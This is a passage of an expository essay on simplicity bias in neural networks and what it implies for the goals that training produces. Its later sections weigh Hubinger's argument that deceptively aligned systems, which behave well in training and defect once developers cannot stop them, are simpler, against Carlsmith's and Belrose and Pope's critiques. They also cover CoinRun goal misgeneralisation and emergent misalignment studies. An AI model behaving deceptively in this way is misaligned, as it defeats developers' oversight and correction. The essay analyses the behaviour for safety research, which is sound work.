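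That so many measures agree is less impressive than it seems, because the most probable functions often have very few 1s or very few 0s, and all the measures give such functions low scores. A function with three 1s among its 128 outputs, for example, has an entropy of 0.16, a critical sample ratio of at most 0.19 and an average sensitivity of at most 0.05, and it never needs more than three AND terms. The measures can therefore agree on most of the functions that come up repeatedly in a sample without measuring the same thing. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the measures differ in which regularities they recognise, and leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

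## Can the link to program length be proved without proxies?

A proof could avoid the disagreements between proxies by comparing networks with programs directly. It would need to translate each into the other. Turning a network into a program is fairly easy, because a computer can simulate any network given its architecture and weights. It is harder to show that every short program has a simple implementation in a network's weights. Simplicity here could be measured by the share of parameter space that implements the program, the size of the weights, or the number of bits needed to describe them. Recent theorems cover all three measures, but only results about the share of parameter space are directly about P(f).

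### How much volume a program takes up

Suppose a network has N weights, each drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1. To make it run a certain program, we must set m of the weights to within 2^(-q), while the other N − m can take any value. Each of the m weights lands in its allowed range with probability 2^(-q), so the program's share of parameter space is about

2^(-mq).

With m = 100 and q = 8, the volume is 2^(-800), whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. Writing down 100 values at 8 bits each also takes 800 bits, so the volume falls exponentially with the length of the description.

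Solomonoff's prior works the same way. Suppose the shortest program for a function has K bits and we feed the machine L random bits. If the first K bits are that program, the machine never reads the other L − K, so they can take any values. This means 2^(L−K) of the 2^L possible strings run the program, a share of 2^(-K).

In a network, however, the unused weights are usually not free. The connections that bring in signals from units outside the program must be close to zero, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' count of teacher networks. If a program uses 10 of the 1,000 units in each layer, this raises the number of constrained weights per layer from 100 to 10,000 and reduces each layer's contribution to the volume from 2^(-100q) to 2^(-10,000q). With continuous weights, the small disturbances from the other 990 units also add up, so each of those connections needs about five extra bits of precision.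 The program could use any 10 units in each layer, but that choice recovers only about 100 bits per layer.

If the prior allows it, one can instead give each unused unit a very negative constant term, so that its ReLU always outputs zero. This needs only 990 conditions per layer, but the number still grows with the width of the network, while the length of the program stays the same.

These calculations give lower bounds on P(f), because other weight settings may compute the same function differently. So although the interference problem prevents this argument from proving that short programs are common in wide networks, they may still be common.

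### A bound for Bayesian learners

Volume also limits the errors of a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Choose a reference network θ* that predicts the data well. Let v be the share of parameter space in which networks agree with θ* on every input, so that their log-probabilities differ from its own by at most ε bits. For any sequence y of n labels,

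average of p_θ(y) over all θ ≥ v × 2^(-nε) × p_θ*(y),

because the networks in that region contribute at least this much on their own. Taking −log2 of both sides gives

learner's total cost ≤ cost for θ* + nε + log2(1/v),

where the cost of a label is −log2 of the probability that the learner gave it.

If θ* needs 1,000 weights at 8 bits each and the rest are free, log2(1/v) is 8,000. Over a million yes/no labels, this adds only 0.008 bits per label, plus ε. If interference multiplies the number of constrained weights by 100, it adds 0.8 bits per label. Guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per label, so the guarantee is then of little use.

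The bound holds even if the source of the inputs changes, for example if a learner sees outdoor photographs first and indoor ones later, as long as θ* predicts both well. But it only limits the total loss, so the learner could make most of its mistakes just after the change.

The argument so far doesn't involve programs. The term log2(1/v) is a code length built from the network's own prior, so it is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any prior favours simplicity by its own measure. Connecting it to Kolmogorov complexity requires showing that log2(1/v) is at most K plus a constant for every program. This bound can't hold for architectures that can't run arbitrary programs. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can run any program within limits on time and memory, but it is not yet known whether the bound holds for them. Straightforward constructions leave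 a factor in front of K because of interference. Even a factor of 2 would lower the guaranteed share for a 1,000-bit program from 2^(-1,000) to 2^(-2,000).

The bound describes exact Bayesian averaging, so it applies to ordinary training only as far as SGD follows volume.

### The learning coefficient

The volume calculation treats a weight as either fixed to a certain precision or free, but many weights are in between. Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning due to Sumio Watanabe, covers these cases. It measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed loss ε above the minimum shrinks:

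V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight w whose best value is 0, it depends on how quickly the loss rises:

| Loss near w = 0 | Width of the range with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| does not depend on w | the whole interval | 0 |

If m weights each add a w² term to the loss and the rest don't affect it, λ is m/2. An error of 2^(-q) in one of the m weights then adds 2^(-2q) to the loss, and substituting ε = 2^(-2q) into the formula gives 2^(-mq) again.

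With n examples, a Bayesian learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so choosing a set of parameters takes about λ log2(n) bits. For m = 1,000 and a million examples, this is roughly 10,000 bits, or 10 bits per weight.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects this volume to data compression. It proves that networks have a two-part code (a description of the model, followed by the encoded data) whose excess length on large datasets depends on the learning coefficient. But this code describes the parameters of one architecture, and the theorem doesn't compare the code's length with that of the shortest program on a universal machine.

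The learning coefficient has two limitations that the Bayesian bound avoids. It describes the limit of unlimited data and ignores the constant c, which can matter a lot for a finite dataset. It also averages the loss over one distribution of inputs, so two networks that agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere count as equally good.

### Why robust programs take up more volume

Two programs of the same length can have different learning coefficients. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows this with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A universal machine simulates another machine by repeatedly reading its code. Murfet and Troiani allow each entry of the code to be misread with some probability and treat these probabilities as continuous parameters. An exact program is the point where all these probabilities are zero, and one can measure the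 volume around that point.

Suppose a program reads one entry of its code once, and misreading it always makes the answer wrong. If the probability of a misreading is e, the answer is wrong with probability e. Murfet and Troiani show that, when calculating λ, the loss can be replaced by a polynomial built from squared errors in the output probabilities. Here that polynomial is proportional to e², so the entry adds 1/2 to λ, like an ordinary weight.

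Now suppose the program runs the calculation three times and takes a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if at least two runs fail, which has probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 3e². The loss is then about 9e⁴, and the entry adds only 1/4 to λ. If the allowed loss is one in a million, e can be as high as 0.018 with the vote but only 0.001 without it. With the vote, the entry reduces the volume by about 6 bits instead of 10.

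The vote makes the program longer and roughly triples its running time. But the extra instructions have a fixed length, while the saving grows with the number of entries the vote protects. For a long enough program, the version with the vote can therefore take up more volume than the shorter version that computes the same function. Solomonoff's prior would always give the longer version less weight, because the weight depends only on a program's length and output.

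Other kinds of internal structure matter too. To a first approximation, the shape of the loss depends on which pairs of code entries can cause errors on the same inputs. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate parts of its code, errors in one part do not interact with errors in the other. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can distinguish between programs that make identical predictions.

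So even if SGD followed volume perfectly, it would not simply favour short descriptions. The proof covers noisy Turing machines that run for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs. Nobody has shown that neural network training favours error correction in the same way.

### The smallest weights that compute a function

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, asks how small the weights can be in a network that computes a given function f. This matters because weight decay pushes networks towards small weights. The paper's theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain one position of memory each time, so they can run any program. Their weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size.

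The weight norm here is the sum of |θ_i|^p over all weights, for some fixed p. With p = 2, it is the sum of squares that weight decay usually penalises. Musat proves that

(smallest norm of a network that computes f) / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Since the smallest nonzero weight has size δ, the left side is at least k, the number of nonzero weights. We can turn such a network into a program by listing those weights. Once the unused units are removed, each weight's position takes about log2(k) bits to specify, and its value takes a constant number of bits on average if the weights are small. The program is therefore about k × log2(k) bits long, plus an amount proportional to the norm.

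In the other direction, the network stores the program in the positions of its nonzero weights. There are enough ways to place k nonzero entries in a b × b matrix for each entry to store nearly log2(K) bits. Two counters step through the rows and columns, a small circuit reads the pattern of nonzero entries one bit at a time, and the rest of the network runs the resulting program.

The approximation may be poor at realistic sizes. For a program of a million bits, K / log2 K is about 50,000, but the sizes in Musat's proof require about 376,000 nonzero entries. For programs shorter than about 65,000 bits, those sizes do not work. A more careful choice of sizes could do better, since the proof only needs the approximation to hold in the limit.

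A ratio close to 1 also allows large differences in probability. An estimate of K that is within 1% for a million-bit program can still be off by 10,000 bits, which changes 2^(-K) by a factor of 2^10,000. The coding theorem is much tighter because its error is a fixed number of bits.

Musat shows that the global optimum under weight decay compresses the data almost as well as the best choice under Solomonoff's prior, again in the limit. The result requires a penalty that depends on the complexity of the task, and it does not show that training reaches this optimum.

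It also doesn't extend to random networks in any simple way. Musat considered increasingly large looped transformers with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, almost no network has a small norm. If that number stays finite, almost every network fails to output anything. The case with infinitely many nonzero weights could still produce a useful prior over programs, but nobody has worked out what that prior looks like.

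Making probability fall exponentially with the norm doesn't give a valid prior either. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, but the probability of each would fall only as β^(-K / log2 K) for some constant β. However large β is, the number of functions eventually grows faster than their probabilities shrink, so the probabilities sum to infinity.

### Circuits instead of programs

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, replaces program length with circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function to within an error ε. Unlike K, circuit size is computable in principle. Circuits also have no loops, so a short program that runs for a long time may need an enormous circuit.

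The networks are ReLU networks with residual connections and any width or depth. Jacot measures their complexity with a sum over the weights, in which each weight counts more if it has a larger effect on the output. The reason for this choice is that one can then remove most of the connections. If the complexity is R, a network with about

R² / ε²

connections can give the same outputs to within ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, even if the original network had billions. A small network of this kind translates into a small circuit.

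Jacot also proves the converse, that small circuits translate into networks of low complexity. The two results don't quite match, because translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, turning 1,000 into a million. The results also depend on how smoothly the function changes with its input, and they leave out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of inputs and outputs.

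The theorem applies to functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error requires more than four times as many gates. For these functions, Jacot's measure of circuit size is nearly convex, and adding functions together increases their combined complexity by at most a constant factor. In convex problems, a method that keeps making local improvements does not get stuck in a poor solution, which suggests how gradient descent might find small circuits. But the theorem's complexity measure is hard to use with gradient descent, and the simpler version that would suit it lacks the full proof. Jacot leaves proving convergence to future work. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise either measure.

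A function can have a small circuit and still have a low prior probability. Parity, for example, is rare in wide random ReLU networks, even though a circuit can compute it with a number of gates proportional to the number of inputs.

### A code designed to match program length

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove a tighter result by choosing how to describe a transformer's weights. They fix most of the weights so that the transformer works as an interpreter for a universal machine. They put the program in the vectors of extra tokens at the start of the input. Their prior assigns probability 2^(-z) to a network with a z-bit program and zero to all other networks.

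The total number of bits for the network and the training labels is then at most a constant above the lowest total any program can achieve under the same time and memory limits. The constant does not depend on the data, and the limits disappear as the transformer gets more layers and a longer context.

But the match with program length comes from a prior that Shaw and colleagues designed for this purpose, so it doesn't show that randomly drawn transformers favour short programs. They also built a more flexible prior that works with gradient-based training. It groups the weights around a few common values, and all layers share the same weights. The interpreter ignores the space after the end of the program, so the weights there can take any value without changing the output.

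They tested this version on parity with three transformers, all of which fitted the training data perfectly:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the labels | not applicable | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest total description | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Shortest total description | 870 | 100% |

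The objective strongly favours the simple solution, but training from random weights does not find it. Training a small two-layer network to copy its input ran into the same problem. The theorem therefore does not describe the usual training objective or what standard optimisers achieve with the new one.

The description length also depends on where the network stores the program. If the program goes into the ordinary weight matrices instead of the extra tokens, the network has to become wider as the program gets longer. The bound on the description length then grows with the square of the program's length, so a 1,000-bit program could need a description of about a million bits.

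An additive constant can also be large in practice. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) acknowledge this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* when comparing Solomonoff induction with specialised methods. They propose measuring program length relative to all the information the learner already has. If that information includes the network's architecture, the constant can become small, but the claim that networks favour simple functions becomes nearly circular. The same problem arises for a universal machine with a built-in network evaluator.

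### Short formulas in a discrete network

Mingard obtains an exact result for a much simpler network, with one hidden layer and weights of −1, 0 or 1. The result uses disjunctive normal form (DNF), which writes a Boolean function as AND terms joined by ORs. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the length of Boolean expressions in the same form. Each such network corresponds to one DNF expression, and the shortest expression for a function corresponds to the network that computes it with the smallest weight norm.

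This correspondence is related to an earlier construction by Mingard and colleagues. If a function outputs 1 for t input combinations, a network with t hidden units can compute it, with one unit to recognise each combination. Shorter DNF expressions need fewer units or fewer connections.

Unlike Musat's theorem, the thesis also covers the prior. Functions with short DNF expressions are exponentially more probable in random networks of this kind, and weight decay further penalises DNF length. Because the weights are discrete, ordinary gradient steps are impossible, so one of the training methods is only modelled on SGD.

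However, a function's shortest DNF expression can be much longer than its shortest program. A short DNF expression always gives a short program, since the program can include the expression. But a short program can compute the parity of 20 inputs, while a DNF expression for it needs 524,288 AND terms with 20 variables each, because DNF cannot compute an intermediate result and reuse it. Deeper networks can, so the correspondence does not directly apply to them.

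## What do these results license about learned goals?

The proofs and experiments so far concern functions, but some AI alignment researchers use them to draw conclusions about goals. They argue that because networks favour simple functions and some goals are simpler than others, training tends to produce systems with the simpler goals. Some add, more worryingly, that many simple goals would lead a capable system to behave well during training only as a means of achieving those goals.

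### Why deception might be the simpler solution

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) calls a system deceptively aligned if it does well in training because it is trying to game the training process. For example, a system that wants gold coins over the long term, and knows that training will change it if it misbehaves, would do what its developers want until they can no longer stop it. Hubinger assumes training so thorough that every candidate system understands exactly what the developers want and behaves perfectly. Honest and deceptive candidates then do equally well on the training data, so the outcome depends on what the training process favours.

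He thinks training runs might end in very different places depending on the path they take, or might nearly all converge on the simplest solution. He expects deception in both cases, but the simplicity argument applies to the second. He cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence for convergence. If one accepts that evidence, he says, the biases of deep learning are "mostly explained by just a Gaussian prior on the weights".

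Hubinger then divides a system into a world model (what it knows), an optimisation procedure (how it plans) and an objective (what it plans for). All the candidates need roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so he compares only their objectives.

| Kind of system | Why it behaves well in training | What its objective has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | it has the intended goal | the whole intended goal |
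| Corrigibly aligned | it aims at whatever the developers want | where in its world model to find what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | good behaviour serves some other long-term goal | any long-term goal, however simple |

The first two descriptions get longer as the intended goal gets more complex, but "the complexity of the deceptively aligned model is essentially fixed". So if the intended goal is complex enough, deception is the simplest solution.

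Hubinger accepts that a bias towards speed would work against deception, because a deceptive system has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its goal. He doesn't expect this to help much, because developers build larger models to allow more computation, and the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalise badly.

He measures deception's advantage over the alternative in bits. An advantage of 10 bits would make deception about 1,000 times as probable, and developers might overcome it with a modest change such as combining several models. An advantage of 10,000 bits would require them to redesign training. He says it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

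### How much could a simpler goal save?

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) tries to estimate an upper limit on how many parameters a deceptive system could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. But a deceptive system also has to understand honesty, so it doesn't save those parameters. It saves only on whatever makes one concept rather than another its goal.

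Carlsmith pictures specifying a goal as pointing to an entry in a list of concepts. With 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. If the intended goal needs a pointer of about average length, a simpler goal's pointer can be at most 50 bits shorter. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that deceptive systems probably can have simpler goals, but that "the relevant simplicity differences may be quite small".

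Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation that Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, and 50 parameters in a trillion would hardly matter. But under a prior that falls as 2^(-K), every bit halves the probability, so 50 bits is a factor of 10^15 in a network of any size. The research on random networks concerns this second kind of simplicity bias. (Carlsmith suspected that the bound behind it was close to trivial, because it applies to any distribution over parameters. He gave more weight to the experiments with LZ complexity.)

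Carlsmith also points out that if SGD selected very strongly for simple goals, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, just because that was the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of this, and a prior of 2^(-K) doesn't imply it either. If the number of suitable goals doubles with each extra bit up to 50, the growing number of goals cancels their falling probability, so the simplest goals get only a fiftieth of the total probability. Under such a prior, Hubinger's shortcut of judging each class by its simplest member can be very inaccurate.

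The simplicity bias that helps networks predict data may also not apply to their goals at all. Simple functions generalise well when the patterns in the world are simple. But as Carlsmith notes, setting aside some views in moral philosophy, no fact about the world makes one final goal the correct one, so we have no comparable reason to expect training to simplify goals.

### The counting argument and four-digit addition

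In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope mainly attack a related argument, that training will probably produce a deceptive system because many more goals would lead to deception than to honest good behaviour. They object that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning. Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions from problems to sums. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 problems get most of the others wrong, yet the network generalised to new problems.

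Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples, so an inability to represent such functions doesn't explain why trained networks generalise well. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen examples. Belrose and Pope report that these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. An ordinarily trained network in the same part of parameter space scored 98.5%.

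These results refute the assumption that all functions are equally likely to be learned. Counting arguments are still in use, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a version in which an AI ends up with one of a vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. That version applies only if there is no good reason to expect training to select for the compatible goals. Simplicity bias is a good reason not to weight all goals equally, but it could make the compatible goals either more or less likely.

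Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, using similar reasoning to predict, wrongly, that SGD prefers overfitting. An overfitted network can output a constant on everything outside the training set, while a network that generalises has to keep giving complicated answers, so overfitting looks simpler.

This parody works less well. A program that gives the right answers to the 992 sums and a constant elsewhere has to store either the answers, which takes about 14,200 bits, or the addition rule plus a list of when to use it. A program for addition alone probably takes a few hundred bits, so a preference for short programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. A deceptive system has nothing comparable to store, because it can work out the right answers from its knowledge of what the developers want. As Steven Byrnes points out in a comment on the essay, every goal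 fits the training data if the best way to pursue it is to give the right answers for now.

Belrose and Pope make a better objection, that the known biases of networks may count against deception. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a deceptive system has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle evidence that nobody is testing it. The experiments on sensitivity support the premise, but they mostly measure averages. Suppose a function behaves normally except when 20 particular input bits are all on. This exception adds at most 20/2^19, or 0.00004, to the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually. For a function that copies one input bit, that average is 1. A bias against average sensitivity would therefore hardly affect whether a network learns such a rare exception, although recognising a real opportunity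 to defect is surely harder than checking 20 bits.

Belrose and Pope also argue that deception requires chains of if-then reasoning, which are hard for shallow networks, and that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones. They put the chance that deception arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. But this reasoning may be less of an obstacle for models that reason in text, since Hahn and Rofin's transformers computed parity easily once they wrote out the intermediate steps.

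### Does the case need Solomonoff induction?

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He used the example of points on a straight line. Countless programs draw the same line, because one can pad the shortest one with comments and unused code. The mistake is to count only one such program and conclude that memorising the points is more likely, since a program that memorises them can do anything elsewhere.

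Another commenter compared the network to a one-megabyte program file, which has eight million bits. If memorising the points takes half the file, four million bits are left free. If drawing the line takes 1,000 bits, 7,999,000 are left free, so about 2^3,999,000 times as many files draw the line as memorise the points.

Belrose and Pope had already dismissed Solomonoff induction as a model of deep learning: "Neural nets look nothing like this." Belrose now asked why reasoning about Turing machines should apply to neural networks, and she wrote elsewhere that by simplicity she did not mean Solomonoff's prior. Hubinger answered that the Solomonoff argument was not his real reason for expecting deception. He said he had used it to show that the essay's reasoning was unsound, and he did not claim to have an airtight argument about networks.

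So neither side wants to give every function equal weight, and neither relies on Solomonoff's prior. Belrose suggested using the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Hubinger liked the idea but said it is hard to get from such a low-level description to a property like deception. Neither attempted the calculation in that exchange.

The simplicity argument therefore doesn't need Solomonoff induction, but it still needs a prior that makes an objective with a short description more probable. In the line-drawing example, shorter descriptions are more probable because unused code can be anything. Unused weights in a network usually can't take arbitrary values, and a post from the AI company Goodfire presents the equivalence of the two priors only as a conjecture.

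Hubinger also argued that larger networks must be more biased towards simplicity because they generalise better. The experiments on width mostly don't support this, since adding units didn't change the complexity of Teney and colleagues' random networks or the accuracy of Peleg and Hein's.

### A coin, an exit and three functions

P(f) is the probability of a complete table, whereas Hubinger's argument depends on the probability of one part of a system, its objective. These probabilities can differ. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. The objective is explicit and simple, but the system's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model proposes. Given enough plans, the planner would probably choose one that exploits a flaw in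 the classifier, such as a plan that tells staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate.

Belrose and Pope go further and hold that a goal is only a way of summarising behaviour. One commenter objected that such summaries can be very informative. Saying that a chess program is trying to win predicts its moves much more compactly than a long list of habits. If so, a bias towards compressible functions could favour systems with goals, but it still would not act on the goal separately from the skill needed to pursue it.

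Training can be consistent with more than one goal, as an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) shows. They trained an agent to collect a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.

The two-input threshold unit can serve as a miniature version. Input x1 is on when the coin is to the right, x2 is on when the exit is to the right, and an output of 1 means "move right". The coin is always at the exit in training, so the only training inputs are 00, where the unit should stay, and 11, where it should move. Three of the six functions the unit can compute fit these cases. The table gives their renormalised prior probabilities with Gaussian weights, first with both inputs on the usual scale and then with a stronger exit signal, where x2 is 2 instead of 1 when on.

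| Function | Apparent goal | Equal signals | Exit signal doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | neither one alone | 50% | 50% |
| copy x1 | reach the coin | 25% | 15% |
| copy x2 | reach the exit | 25% | 35% |

The most probable function matches neither goal. Doubling the exit signal makes "reach the exit" more than twice as probable as "reach the coin", even though the descriptions of both goals stay the same. In this example, the prior favours the goal whose cue is more prominent in the input.

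The tests of whether SGD follows the prior also leave out the inputs that matter most for learned goals. Mingard and colleagues compared functions on test images from the same collection as the training images. Two systems with different goals could give identical answers on all of those images, and so count as the same function, yet differ in situations that neither training nor testing covered. Training that doesn't determine the goal also resembles the experiments with 16 or 30 images, where the prior predicted the results of training least accurately.

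### Does simplicity predict which rule wins?

According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix the CoinRun failure. A vast number of strange policies would have fitted the altered episodes without seeking the coin in other episodes, but they all seem more complicated than coin-seeking. This is the best reply to the objection that the measurements are too crude to support any conclusions about goals, because even a rough bias towards simplicity makes some generalisations vastly more likely than they would be if all functions were equally likely.

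The experiment doesn't show that program length decided the outcome, because "simpler" is a judgement made after the fact. Hubinger's example has the same problem. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and he says that when the colours are swapped, it always classifies by colour. Colour does seem simpler than shape, but it may just be more prominent in the pixels, like the doubled exit signal.

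Marty and colleagues come closest to a real prediction. They accurately forecast when a network would switch between using a digit's colour and using its shape. But their networks were classifiers without goals in any demanding sense, and "simple" meant quickly learned. The result supports the idea that networks favour easily learned features, which would count against the simplicity argument if long-term goals are hard to learn.

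One could directly test whether program length predicts which goal agents learn by training them where two goals fit every training episode, and the goal with the shorter program, such as a hidden-parity rule, is harder to learn. If agents reliably chose the other goal, that would show that learning speed matters more than program length.

CoinRun also provides little evidence about deception. Byrnes points out that those agents were far too limited to collect the coin as part of a longer plan, so a few altered episodes could correct them. A system that could plan this way would pass the altered episodes whatever its goal was.

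### A gap of a few bits

For systems that can plan this way, the dispute comes down to two quantities. Let k be the number of bits it takes to specify the intended goal, and m the number of extra bits that a system needs in order to behave deceptively. Let q be the share of the prior over goals that belongs to goals that would motivate deception. Under a prior of 2^(-K), deception is more probable than the intended goal by a factor of about

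q × 2^(k − m).

With k = 50, m = 0 and q = 1/2, the factor is about 6 × 10^14. If m is 60 instead, the intended goal is about 2,000 times as probable as deception.

Hubinger in effect sets m to zero. In his view a deceptive system needs more computation but no more code, since every capable system already has the knowledge and planning ability. Byrnes similarly assumes a system that is already able to deceive. Carlsmith thinks that reasoning about when to defect could take extra parameters. None of them has measured k or m, and existing methods are too imprecise for the task:

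| Quantity | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Storing 992 sums rather than learning to add | about 14,000 |
| Most that a simpler goal saves, by Carlsmith's estimate | about 50 |
| Lead of deception in Hubinger's optimistic case | 10 |
| A 50-character description of a network's map, which the simplicity-bias bound ignores | 400 |
| Possible error in the probability of one labelling of 1,000 photographs | about 100 |

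Adding is so much simpler than memorising sums that almost any reasonable measure of simplicity ranks them correctly. But a gap of 10 or 50 bits is smaller than the errors in measurement, and changing the programming language could reverse it. The errors might partly cancel when we compare two similar networks, but they would have to cancel almost completely for such a small gap to be reliable.

The formula also assumes that probability falls as 2^(-K), but the simplicity-bias bound gives only an upper limit. A goal with a short description could still be very improbable, as the parity function is in wide ReLU networks.

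### Starting from a pretrained model

In the comments, Hubinger wrote that he worries most about deception that arises after pretraining, and that he thinks deception is unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text. Further training starts from a model that already has concepts and habits, so the relevant prior is over the goals it can reach with small changes rather than the goals random weights would produce. A goal that would take a long program from scratch may need only a slight adjustment to something the model already represents. Carlsmith considers a version of this, in which concepts that matter during training are easier to turn into goals. He notes that this would help the intended goal too, because few concepts matter more during training than what the developers are asking for.

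Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns bad behaviour from narrow training data and then also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The narrow data fit both "behave badly in this kind of task" and "behave badly in general", so experiments on it show which way a pretrained model generalises. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recorded models' internal activations on the evaluation questions before the narrow training, and could predict from them how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The starting model therefore appears to influence the result on each question, which a prior over random networks could not predict.

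Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong example. This might mean that broad misbehaviour is the easier solution for these models to reach, but they tested only one narrow dataset and did not measure the complexity of either solution.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more fragile than earlier work implied. After narrow training made a model misbehave, a few good examples seemed to restore it almost at once. The researchers traced most of this recovery to a difference in response length between the sets of training examples. When they evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The apparent change of values had depended largely on a superficial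 property of the text. The researchers also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment, so it is doubtful that these models had acquired a new goal with a simplicity that could be measured.
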